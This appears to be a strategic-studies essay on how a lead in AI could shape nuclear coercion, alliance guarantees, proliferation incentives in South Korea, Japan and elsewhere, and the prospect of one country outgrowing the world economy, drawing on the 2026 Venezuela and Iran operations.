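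AI would be more reliable at detecting that a rival is preparing to use nuclear weapons than at predicting which demands would lead it to do so. For example, AI might detect that the rival had started to move warheads out of storage, a sign that the leading state should stop pressing its demands. This warning helps only if the leading state can still stop, and if it can decide to do so before the rival finishes its preparations.

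A government's declared red lines may differ from the threshold at which it would use nuclear weapons, and the usual error is to assume they match. It may announce lines that it would not defend with nuclear weapons, because the announcement might still deter someone. It may also have a threshold that it has never announced, or has not thought about.

A nuclear state's past restraint does not show that it would tolerate a larger attack, though people often treat it as if it did. In 2016 India said that its soldiers had raided militant camps just across the line that divides Kashmir. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a site inside Pakistan proper, and in 2025 India hit nine sites and then air bases. Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons in response to any of these attacks. That record is consistent with Pakistan absorbing a still larger attack, but it is equally consistent with a nuclear threshold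 just above the last strike.

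## States without nuclear weapons and allies under a nuclear umbrella

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so a leader in AI can attack them without fearing nuclear retaliation from the victim, though it may still have to fear retaliation from the victim's allies. More than 30 of these countries, including Japan, South Korea and most NATO members, rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call this extended deterrence, or a nuclear umbrella.

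How far the leader in AI can coerce a country without nuclear weapons therefore depends on whether a nuclear power protects it, and which one. Venezuela and Iran had no nuclear protector when the United States attacked them in 2026. Iran's 2025 partnership treaty with Russia did not oblige either country to defend the other. Japan is protected by the United States, which would be the lagging power if China led in AI but could also be the leader itself.

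### Venezuela after the raid

The United States removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by force after threats failed to make him give up power. It had gathered warships off the coast and pressed him for months, and Trump reportedly told him to leave in a phone call in November 2025. On 3 January 2026 American forces captured him and flew him to the United States to face drug charges.

It then had more success coercing the government he left behind. Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Seelke's *Venezuela’s Post-Maduro Political Transition And U.S. Policy* describes economic deals, a military agreement and American pressure on the new government to cut ties with Washington's adversaries. Links' *Delcy Rodríguez is bending over backward to accommodate Washington*, a hostile account from the left, says she changed her foreign and oil policy while facing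 the prospect of a second, heavier attack.

Progress towards elections has been slower. The government and the opposition are negotiating over a new supreme court and electoral council, and American officials have suggested a vote in late 2027 or early 2028. The ruling party can sell oil on American terms and stay in power, but it might lose an election.

### Iran after nine months

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) reports more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, before a ceasefire in April. *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (Price, 2026) reviews each of the American aims. The table compares what force achieved with what Iran conceded.

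| American aim | What force achieved | What Iran conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles and the factories that make them | Trump claimed 90 per cent of missiles and launchers, later 82 per cent of missiles | Nothing |
| Destroy the navy and air force | Nearly all of both, apart from small boats | Nothing |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Damaged nuclear sites, but about 440 kg of enriched uranium remains | A promise in June to dilute the most enriched uranium, in a deal that soon collapsed |
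| End support for armed groups abroad | Strikes on militias in Iraq, and Israel's war against Hezbollah in Lebanon | Nothing, and Hezbollah refuses to disarm |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | American convoys through the strait | Two weeks of safe passage in April |

The strait was open before the war. Some of the destruction may also be temporary, since The Intercept (2026) reported that leaked American intelligence assessments found evidence of Iran restoring its missile forces.

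Removing buried uranium, unlike sinking a navy, is very hard to do without the other side's consent. Experts told Price that seizing Iran's uranium without its permission would be dangerous and would take a large American force. So the United States has tried to make Iran give it up, first by bombing and then with sanctions and a naval blockade.

Killing Iran's leaders may have made this harder. According to NPR's *After 6 months of war, Iran's battered regime remains entrenched*, Khamenei's son succeeded him and the government took an even harder line. Analysts in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) say nobody in Iran can now agree to a deal. Alan Eyre, a former American negotiator, said, "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner."

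Assurance has also been a problem. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, complained that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement. In Republic World's *'Risk of Renewed Conflict'*, he describes Fearon's commitment problem when he asks what the point of a new agreement would be if war began again two months later.

It also hasn't always been clear what Iran would have to do. Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, who runs a research organisation on Iran's economy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that sanctions fail as coercion if nobody defines the change in behaviour they are meant to produce. Trump said on 1 December that he was no longer looking for an agreement, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. A blockade can still weaken Iran if it comes with no demand, but Iran then can't end it by complying.

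### Protection without nuclear weapons

A country without nuclear weapons may still be able to deter an attack. Iran had no nuclear weapon, but it could close a strait that carried about a fifth of the world's oil and hit America's partners. The head of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab states, says Iran attacked member states with more than 7,000 missiles and drones. Gulf governments warned Trump that more bombing of Iran could bring attacks on their energy plants, and Khaleej Times reports that this danger was one of his reasons for holding off.

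This protection was limited. It did not prevent the war, which had killed 3,375 Iranians by late August, according to the World Health Organization. Iran's consumer prices in October were almost 90 per cent higher than a year earlier. But the protection seems to have helped stop the bombing from resuming on the same scale.

Venezuela could make no threat comparable to Iran's. The United States also left most of Venezuela's government in place, with officials who could still give orders, and first asked for things they could grant without losing power. Either difference could explain why Venezuela conceded more than Iran, and two cases are too few to separate their effects.

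### What AI did in the two operations

The evidence is weaker for Venezuela. The Wall Street Journal, in a report also carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, cited unnamed people who said the military had used Anthropic's model Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the raid. The Defense Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Anthropic says in Fox News' *US troops blasted through steel doors 'like it was like papier-mache'* that it cannot comment on any specific operation. It remains unclear what the model did.

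Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, confirmed that it used AI. He said AI tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, and that humans made the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name a system, according to DefenseScoop. But Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before.

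Claude's part in this is less certain. The Washington Post's sources, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, said that Maven and Claude together suggested and ranked hundreds of targets. Reuters reported that it was unclear how the military had used Anthropic's tools, according to The Statesman's *War by algorithm*.

If the tenfold gain had applied throughout, AI would have cut more than a year of bombing to 38 days. That could be decisive against an enemy that would use the year to hide its weapons, but the faster bombing did not get the uranium out of the ground. Speed can also multiply mistakes, because an error rate of 1 per cent means ten wrong targets in a day of 1,000 strikes. On the first day, the bombing of a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people. American officials told The New York Times that an investigation had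 found the United States responsible, though that finding does not show that AI chose the target.

The United States was far stronger than either country before it had any of these tools, so the two operations are better evidence of what overwhelming force can compel than of how much AI adds.

### Risking New York for Paris

A country that threatens nuclear war to defend an ally has to risk its own cities for territory it values less than its own. In 1961 Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris, and France went on building its own arsenal. Schelling thought a threat to defend the homeland is credible even if nobody states it, while a threat to defend another country has to be made credible.

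One way to do this is to station troops in the ally's country, so that an attacker would have to kill some of them. Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argued in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces stationed mainly to die do not deter well. Troops deter better if they can affect the outcome of the fighting, and a rival with a large AI lead might take away that ability.

Denis Healey, a former British defence secretary, said that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. An alliance can therefore be in political trouble even while the threat of retaliation still deters an attack.

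### If China led and threatened Japan

Suppose China leads in AI and tells Japan to expel the more than 50,000 American troops based there or face attack. On a scale where the United States would lose 100 in an all-out nuclear war, it would lose 20 if China got its way. The probabilities below are invented.

| American choice | China backs down | China gets its way | All-out nuclear war | Expected American loss |
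|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concede | 0% | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Fight conventionally with roughly equal forces | 70% | 25% | 5% | 10 |
| Fight conventionally against far superior forces | 10% | 85% | 5% | 22 |
| Use a nuclear weapon first | 40% | 30% | 30% | 36 |

When the United States and China are about equal, the United States does better by fighting than by conceding, and China has to choose between accepting a likely defeat and escalating. If AI gives China far better drones, missiles and targeting, a conventional defence becomes slightly worse for the United States than conceding. The United States can then save its position only by using nuclear weapons first, which is worse still. The decision to start a nuclear war has shifted from China to the United States, even though China has not touched the American arsenal.

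The same probabilities lead to a different choice if China is invading the United States. The United States might rate the loss of its own territory at 90. Its expected loss is then 90 if it concedes, 81.5 if it fights a losing conventional war and 57 if it uses a nuclear weapon first, so its nuclear threat is credible.

As in the brinkmanship model, L is the loss from conceding and D the loss in a nuclear war. If first use leads to nuclear war with probability w and fails to stop the enemy with probability k, it is better than conceding when

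D/L < (1 − k)/w.

The numbers in the table give a limit of 2.3. D/L is 5 for Japan and 1.1 for the American homeland. Protecting an ally is not equivalent to self-defence, because the protector may have the same warheads in both cases but much less reason to use them for an ally.

China could not know the figures in this table. If it thought there was a 10 per cent chance that Washington would use nuclear weapons first anyway, that would add 3 percentage points to its risk of all-out war. The added risk might be enough to deter China from trying to take a minor prize. NATO had a similar problem in the Cold War, when it expected to lose a conventional war in Europe and threatened to use nuclear weapons first. The Soviet Union never invaded, though it may never have wanted to.

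The American promise to defend allies is weakest over small losses, such as those the Philippines, a treaty ally, faces in the South China Sea. The United States says the treaty covers armed attacks on Philippine ships there, but Chinese crews have mostly used water cannon and ramming, which arguably fall short of an armed attack. The United States deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, which is not a treaty ally, but American officials might still think that losing Taiwan would do more harm than losing some formal allies.

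### If the protector leads

Suppose the United States has the AI lead and China threatens Japan. The United States might not need to threaten nuclear war, because it could defend Japan with conventional forces. If missile defence and other forms of damage limitation cut its loss in a nuclear war to below about 47, even using nuclear weapons first would be better for it than conceding. That is a cut of just over half, whereas the leader needed a cut of 88 per cent to win the disputed island. The smaller cut is enough here because the alliance is worth four times as much to the leader as the island was.

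Defenses that protect the country leading in AI may not cover its allies. If China could no longer do much damage to American cities, it could threaten Tokyo instead. Ebtesam Al-Ketbi of the Emirates Policy Center, a think tank, described a similar pattern in the Gulf: "The United States strikes Iran, but Iran does not strike America directly ..." After six months of war, the Council on Foreign Relations judged America's Gulf partners vulnerable to Iranian attack. An ally can therefore fear being drawn into its protector's war as much as it fears being abandoned when it is attacked.

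An ally also has to worry about what the leader in AI will ask for. When Oman negotiated with Iran over the Strait of Hormuz in August, Trump threatened to bomb Oman, an American ally. A lead in AI would give the US more of this kind of leverage if an ally's air defences ran on American models. The ally could avoid this by keeping less capable systems of its own, but it would then be weaker against the enemy the alliance exists to deter.

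### The American umbrella in Europe

The United States keeps roughly 100 nuclear bombs at bases in Europe, and its officials say the nuclear umbrella will stay while Europeans take over more of their own conventional defence. Under this arrangement, if European armies began to lose a war, the United States would have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first in a conflict it had mostly left to others.

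Trump has also given allies reasons to doubt that the United States would defend them. When asked in June 2025 whether he would honour NATO's promise of mutual defence, he said it depended on the definition. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on eight NATO members to get Greenland from Denmark, then withdrew the threat the same month. Denmark kept Greenland but learned that the United States, its protector, could also make demands of it.

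France and Britain have offered to supplement the American guarantee. In July 2025 they declared that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, which remain independent, and that any extreme threat to Europe would bring a response from both. In March 2026 President Macron invited European allies to take part in French nuclear exercises and perhaps host French nuclear-capable aircraft for limited periods. The French president alone would still decide whether to use the weapons.

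Britain and France have more at stake in Europe than the United States does. If France's loss from Russia taking Poland were 35 rather than 20, D/L would fall from 5 to 2.9, which is closer to the limit of 2.3 but still above it. The combined British and French stockpile is less than an eighth of Russia's, and neither country has a missile defence that could reduce its losses much. Britain's submarines also carry American-made Trident missiles from a shared pool that the United States maintains, so Britain's offer of protection cannot fully replace the American one.

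The French offer depends on who is president. The next presidential election is in April 2027, and Marine Le Pen, whose party leads many polls, has said that the French deterrent must remain French.

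## New and larger arsenals as an answer to an AI lead

An ally that doubts both American and French protection might consider building its own bomb, and so might a state that never had a protector. Nuclear weapons can make up for weak conventional forces, as they did for NATO in the Cold War. In 1974 Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, said his country would not ruin itself on a nuclear programme if its conventional forces were good enough. India's forces were much stronger, and Pakistan built the bomb. A state facing the drone armies of a country that leads in AI could be in a similar position, and it might find nuclear weapons, first built in 1945, easier to copy than the leading country's AI.

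### Who wants the bomb and who can get it

Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later dismantled its arsenal. More than a dozen others started weapons programmes and stopped. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, attribute these outcomes to whether a state wants the bomb enough to pay for it and whether its enemies would let it finish.

In Debs and Monteiro's account, a state wants the bomb if it faces a serious threat that no ally reliably covers. It can finish building one if its enemies would lose more by attacking the programme than by living with the result. Strong states can often deter such an attack themselves, but weak ones need an ally. Debs and Monteiro find no case of a weak state without a protector getting the bomb. A reliable ally removes the reason to build one, but an ally the state doubts may still deter attacks while it builds.

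An AI lead would give other states more reason to want nuclear weapons, but it would also let the leading state attack their nuclear programmes with less harm to itself. Suppose all-out nuclear war would do the leading state 100 units of harm, and a rival's new arsenal would do it 15. The leading state would tolerate the arsenal if a war to stop the programme would do it 30 units of harm, but would attack if its AI lead reduced that harm to 8. A protector could still deter the attack if the leading state saw more than a 7 per cent chance that the protector would escalate it to all-out nuclear war.

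That is close to the 5 per cent credibility that Healey thought would deter an attacker, and far below the 95 per cent he thought would reassure allies. An ally whose protector's credibility falls between these figures may both want a bomb and have time to build one. If China gained a growing AI lead, Japan and South Korea could spend years in this range, and they would have a reason to start building before the American promise became too weak to protect them.

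Ten is a small number of cases to build a theory on. Knowing that a state built a bomb also makes it easy to call the ally that protected it unreliable.

### Latency and the time spent exposed

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb but has not done so. A state can acquire much of this ability legally, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members enrich uranium for civilian use under inspection and leave on three months' notice. Latency shortens the period in which an enemy could discover a weapons programme and attack it.

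The table shows the chance that a secret programme stays hidden until it is finished. The monthly chances of discovery are invented, and the higher one represents better AI surveillance.

| Time needed | 2% chance of discovery each month | 10% chance each month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 89% | 53% |
| 2 years | 62% | 8% |
| 5 years | 30% | 0.2% |

AI could help intelligence agencies connect purchases, travel and satellite images that look innocent on their own. Syria worked on a secret reactor for about six years before Israel identified and bombed it in 2007, and better software might have found it sooner. A state with a lead in AI could also sabotage a programme without admitting it. Debs and Monteiro say no state facing a credible threat of preventive attack has ever hidden a programme until it had the bomb, and they already thought it highly unlikely that any would in future.

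But the prospect of better surveillance is a reason to hurry. A state that needs two years has a 62 per cent chance of staying hidden if it starts now, but only 8 per cent if it waits until the leader's new systems are working. Better surveillance could also prevent some wars by showing that a suspected programme doesn't exist. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

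Latency is not always safe either. Iran had enriched uranium but no bomb when Israel and the United States attacked it.

### South Korea

South Korea has more public support for building a bomb than any other likely candidate. In the Asan Institute's *South Koreans and Their Neighbors 2026* (2026), a record 80 per cent wanted one. Support fell to 63 per cent if a bomb meant international sanctions and to 52 per cent if American troops left. A July poll in Korea JoongAng Daily's *South Korean support for nuclear armament nears 70% amid North Korean threat* (2026) found 69 per cent support, and an August poll in The Korea Times' *65% of S. Koreans support nuclear armament* (2026) found 65 per cent.

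These polls fit Debs and Monteiro's theory only partly. In the Asan survey, confidence that the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend South Korea rose ten points to 59 per cent, but support for a South Korean bomb rose too. In the August poll, 58 per cent of those who saw no risk of North Korea starting a war still wanted South Korea to have the bomb. Some people may want it for status or independence, or as insurance against threats other than the North.

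The government is much more cautious. Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation* reports that President Lee Jae Myung ruled out a bomb in June 2026, arguing that Japan and Taiwan would follow and that a country so dependent on exports could not survive the sanctions. His second reason fits the political scientist Etel Solingen's rival theory that governments reliant on foreign trade tend to avoid nuclear weapons.

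South Korean experts and officials are sceptical too, but their view depends on the alliance. In a 2024 survey of 175 of them, reported by NK News, a slim majority opposed a bomb. Half of the opponents would change their minds if the United States abandoned its commitments, which would leave about a quarter of the group opposed. President Trump has since given them some reasons to worry. According to The Straits Times' *Trump ‘clearly’ wants dialogue with Pyongyang* (2026), he ordered a joint exercise scaled back in August and complained that South Korea had not helped in the Iran war.

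Debs and Monteiro think threats of abandonment work only on allies that are weak compared with their enemies. The United States used such threats to stop a South Korean programme in the 1970s. South Korea now has stronger conventional forces than the North, so Washington would probably have to offer more protection instead. It offered more in the Washington Declaration of 2023 and, as Perry World House's *Breaking Bad* describes, sought a written promise that Seoul would stay non-nuclear. South Korean support for a bomb fell from 70 per cent in 2022 to 59 per cent in 2023, but rose to 71 per cent in 2024.

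In 2023 Lee's predecessor, Yoon Suk Yeol, said South Korea could build a bomb within a year. That may be optimistic, because the country has no plant to make the nuclear material. South Korea needs American consent to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel covered by the two countries' nuclear agreement, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*. Seoul wants to loosen these rules for civilian purposes, but The Korea Times' *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (2026) reported in October that the issue was helping to slow wider talks.

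### Japan, Poland and Saudi Arabia

The estimates of time in this table are rough, and they would be too long if a state had already started in secret.

| Country | Latent capability | Time to a first weapon | Exposure while building |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Advanced reactor industry, no enrichment or reprocessing plant | A year by Yoon's claim, probably longer | North Korean attack, sanctions, loss of American troops |
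| Japan | Enrichment, and about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, mostly held abroad | Three to five years for a prototype, in a government paper leaked in 2006 | Chinese or North Korean attack, sanctions |
| Poland | One research reactor and no nuclear power station | No good public estimate, probably many years | Russian attack, a break with NATO allies |
| Saudi Arabia | Very little of its own | No good public estimate, probably many years unless another state supplied weapons | Iranian or Israeli attack, loss of American support |

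Japan has the capability to build nuclear weapons, but political resistance is strong because it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. Since 1967 its policy has been not to make, possess or host nuclear weapons. A speaker in USALI's *Talking Points* describes growing calls in Japan for nuclear sharing, in which Japanese aircraft might deliver American bombs in a war, and some talk of Japan building its own.

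Whether Japan builds a nuclear bomb may depend heavily on whether South Korea does. Dang (2026), in *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons*, describes a CSIS survey of experts and officials in both countries. Most were sceptical of a bomb, but support in either country could rise quickly if the other built one. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of building a bomb for its own reasons. The chance that both build one is 1 per cent if their choices are independent, but 10 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance of following the other.

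Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that his country should look at options related to nuclear weapons. Stationing French or American weapons in Poland would be much quicker than building Polish ones. Poland would also spend years building its weapons within easy reach of Russian missiles, and during that time it would rely on the same allies whose reliability it doubted.

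Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said repeatedly that his country would get a bomb if Iran did. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) complains that Washington is willing to let the Saudis enrich uranium. But a day after the United States and Saudi Arabia signed their nuclear deal, Trump made it conditional on Saudi recognition of Israel. Saudi Arabia also signed a mutual defence agreement with nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2025. Pakistan's protection would avoid the years of exposure while Saudi Arabia built its own bomb, but it is unclear whether the agreement includes nuclear weapons.

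The American response would matter to all four. Of the 42 American experts Chevreuil (2026) interviewed, 40 said people in their circles often discussed "friendly proliferation", the spread of nuclear weapons to friendly states. That does not mean they supported it. In KEI's *America's Nuclear Red Line* (2025), only 20 per cent of Americans backed a South Korean bomb and 24 per cent a Japanese one.

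### Ten warheads or four hundred

The danger remains after a state finishes its first bomb, because a new arsenal is small. In the next table, each warhead has its own mobile launcher. The leader has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and an 80 per cent chance of intercepting each surviving warhead. All failures are independent.

| Warheads | Chance that none survives the strike | Chance that none arrives |
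|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 400 | About one in a billion | 1.8% |

The same technology would give the AI leader a good chance of disarming a new nuclear state but almost no chance of disarming an established one. A new arsenal would probably also lack submarines and early-warning satellites, so it would depend on a few missile trucks that AI could help the leader track.

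A 10 per cent chance of losing a city may still deter a state that leads in AI if it only wants an island. But if that state expects its rival's arsenal to grow from 10 warheads to 100, it has a reason to attack while the arsenal is small.

### China's silos and Russia's new weapons

States that already have nuclear weapons could respond to a rival's AI lead by building more. China is expanding its arsenal, but fear of an American AI lead probably did not start the build-up. Researchers found about 300 new Chinese missile silos in satellite images in 2021, a year before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and China must have planned the silos earlier still. More likely reasons are American missile defence, accurate American conventional weapons, a possible conflict over Taiwan, and the wish for an arsenal that matches China's status. The Chinese government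 has not explained the expansion in detail.

Fear of AI could still influence what China builds next. More decoys and hiding places would suggest that it expected to keep its mobile launchers hidden. More silos on high alert could mean that it expected AI to find those launchers and wanted missiles it could fire before an attack landed. But silos alone don't show whether China is worried about AI.

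Russia's motives are better documented. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Six months later he unveiled weapons including Burevestnik and Poseidon, but he presented them as an answer to American missile defence, not to AI. Prestige may also be part of their appeal. Russia announced successful tests of Burevestnik and Poseidon in October 2025.

Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. He treats AI mainly as a new danger in how they would use those arsenals, not as the cause of the expansion. Pimpale expects AI to become a cause of expansion if governments start to believe it threatens their deterrents.

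### Whether the leader could outbuild the additions

Pimpale thinks a larger arsenal would protect a lagging state in the short term, until the leader used its cheaper production to catch up. The earlier silo calculation helps estimate how much cheaper that production would have to be. With an 80 per cent chance of destroying a silo with each warhead, 600 warheads left 12 of 300 silos. If the target doubles its silos to 600, adding 300 missiles, the leader needs about 1,575 warheads to leave no more than 12, which is 975 more than before. To keep up without outspending the target, the leader must build each extra warhead for less than about a third of what a new silo and missile cost the target. Halving its costs would not achieve this, but a tenfold reduction would be more than enough.

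The target can improve these odds with empty silos. The Carter administration planned to move 200 MX missiles among 4,600 shelters. Aiming two warheads at every shelter would have taken 9,200 warheads, but an attacker that knew which shelters held missiles would have needed only 400. An AI lead in surveillance could therefore matter more against this defense than one in manufacturing.

### What a treaty could offer the leader

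Pimpale suggests a treaty could limit surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. But he sees no reason for the leading country to sign one if only the weaker side gains, and says arms control has worked only when both sides gave something up.

The weaker side could offer to limit its new warheads, keep its missiles off high alert and give up any dead hand. Suppose these measures removed a 0.5 per cent annual risk of accidental nuclear war. Over ten years, a leader that would lose 100 in such a war would avoid an expected loss of nearly 5, about as much as it would gain from winning the disputed island. It would also save the cost of outbuilding the weaker side's additions to its arsenal.

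Some of Kimball's proposals would even favour the AI leader. He wants nuclear states to declare that the sole purpose of their weapons is to deter nuclear attack, and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A leader with far superior drones would give up little by making that declaration, while its target would give up the threat to answer a drone attack with nuclear weapons. The target may also need prompt retaliation to protect its silos. It would probably want limits on interceptors or submarine tracking in return. Both sides can count large interceptors and satellites fairly easily, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was being used to design.

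The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defence, and a companion agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers when the Soviet Union was adding them quickly. The bargain was easier because the defences the United States gave up did not yet work well. The United States left the treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, and Russia did not unveil the weapons it described as its answer until 2018. A state that accepts limits from a country leading in AI would need a notice period long enough to rebuild what it gave up.

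## Outgrowing nuclear rivals instead of coercing them

A country with a large AI lead might not need concessions from its nuclear rivals if its economy grew so much larger than theirs that they no longer mattered. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. He calls the essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. If he is right, a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way.

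### Growth that speeds itself up

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. When two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant, so an American economy eight times the size of Britain's would remain eight times the size.

Davidson thinks AGI would change this. A country could spend its output on chips and robots that do the work of people, and their work would pay for more chips and robots. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. He models this with the equation

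Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k sets how strongly size feeds growth. At any moment, the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows a leader that starts at 60 and a laggard that starts at 40, with k at 1/1200.

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's growth rate |
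|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 5% | 3.3% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% | 10% | 5% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% | 20% | 6.7% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% | 100% | 9.1% |
| 19.9 | 12,000 | 119 | 99% | 1,000% | 9.9% |

The equation gives the leader infinite output in year 20, which is impossible, so it can only describe the years before physical limits slow growth. But Davidson's argument doesn't depend on infinite growth. Two countries on the same curve stay the same number of years apart, and at today's growth rate of 3 per cent, a country 50 per cent larger is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which would make the leader 128 times as large as the follower.

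The laggard's output nearly triples by year 19, so it can afford a larger arsenal than it had at the start.

### More than half of world output

The table assumes that the two countries do not trade and that no technology passes between them. Once countries trade, growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output. If the countries that produce the other 75 per cent traded with each other but not with the United States, the American share would fall to 3 per cent in 15 years under the same equation. A country can outgrow everyone else on its own only if it starts with more than half of world output.

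Davidson thinks an AI lead could get the United States or China to that point. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1 to 8 per cent. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73 per cent. The same increase would give China two-thirds. Britain's rise is weak evidence for this, because it took four centuries and stopped far short of half.

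A bloc of countries could outgrow its rivals sooner than a single country could. By Davidson's rough figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia already produce 50.5 per cent of world output. At today's growth rate, that puts them only about eight months ahead of the rest of the world. For an eight-month lead to give them a 99 per cent share, output would have to double about every five weeks. Without Australia, the bloc's share would also fall below half.

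### Parts from abroad

No country makes everything it needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a country that stopped trading would have to rediscover how to build them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. In that case, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could also threaten to end trade to negotiate better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

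He thinks a leader might accept the loss because fast growth would soon make up for it. Recovering from a two-thirds loss of output takes about 1.6 doublings, which is 19 months if output doubles every year but nearly 50 years at the recent growth rate.

The reply depends on every country losing the same proportion of its output. If the break cut the leader's output to a third but the laggard's only to half, a lead of 60 to 40 would become 20 to 20. Before cutting off its suppliers, the leader would therefore need to know which ones it could replace.

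### Copying the leader

Davidson finds the objection about copying the most convincing. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for decades. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to build. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart to learn how to copy it.

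To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. This would be especially hard because AI is more useful when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. In one of Davidson's examples, American AI systems tell German workers how to build robots in German factories. American companies might earn much of the profit, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots and the government could tax their output.

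He concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a group of American allies extending today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that seized power and ran the government with obedient AI might also do it.

A bloc that outgrew its rivals would set a dangerous precedent for its own members. If 51 of 100 equal economies can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresee this may refuse to start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a national government can stop part of its own country from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to a bloc, which he thinks is the most likely case.

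### Sunlight and other unclaimed resources

A leader could also grow by taking resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured most of the rest could become vastly richer than one confined to the planet, if it had enough raw materials.

This would increase the leader's share of world output only if arriving first let it claim a larger share of the available sunlight than its existing share of output. A country with 60 per cent of world output would keep the same share if it claimed 60 per cent of the sunlight, but would come to dominate if its early start let it claim over 90 per cent. Davidson does not decide which is more likely.

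Even without that advantage, space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose better technology gives the leader 90 per cent of world output. Other countries can catch up once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, unless it has already claimed 90 per cent of the Sun's energy. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming territory in space, but there is no police force to enforce it.

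### A lead of a few months

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson that copying would be too slow for lagging countries to keep up. If the leader's AI made technology advance 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Human engineers in another country would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems had replaced the people who know the secrets.

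Kokotajlo thinks that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. His confidence deserves some caution because he first made a similar argument in a 2019 essay and later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of its key steps was "importantly flawed".

Davidson answers that the laggards would have advanced AI too, either their own or bought from the leader's companies. He also expects rapid software progress to end years before the slower work of building factories is finished, which would give others time to catch up.

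The disagreement is largely about how fast factories and robots can multiply. Davidson considers a single company that has $1 trillion of physical capital, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world, and nine months before its rivals match its AI. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion in that time. If it doubled once a year, which is roughly what Davidson expects just after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion. He now finds faster doubling more plausible than he did at first, because the company's AI would keep improving during its lead, but he still thinks the company would probably fall short.

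### The tasks that hold growth back

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain why it might not. They treat production as a set of tasks that all depend on each other, so the scarcest task limits the total. Suppose output needs two tasks, A and B, and equals

1/(1/A + 1/B).

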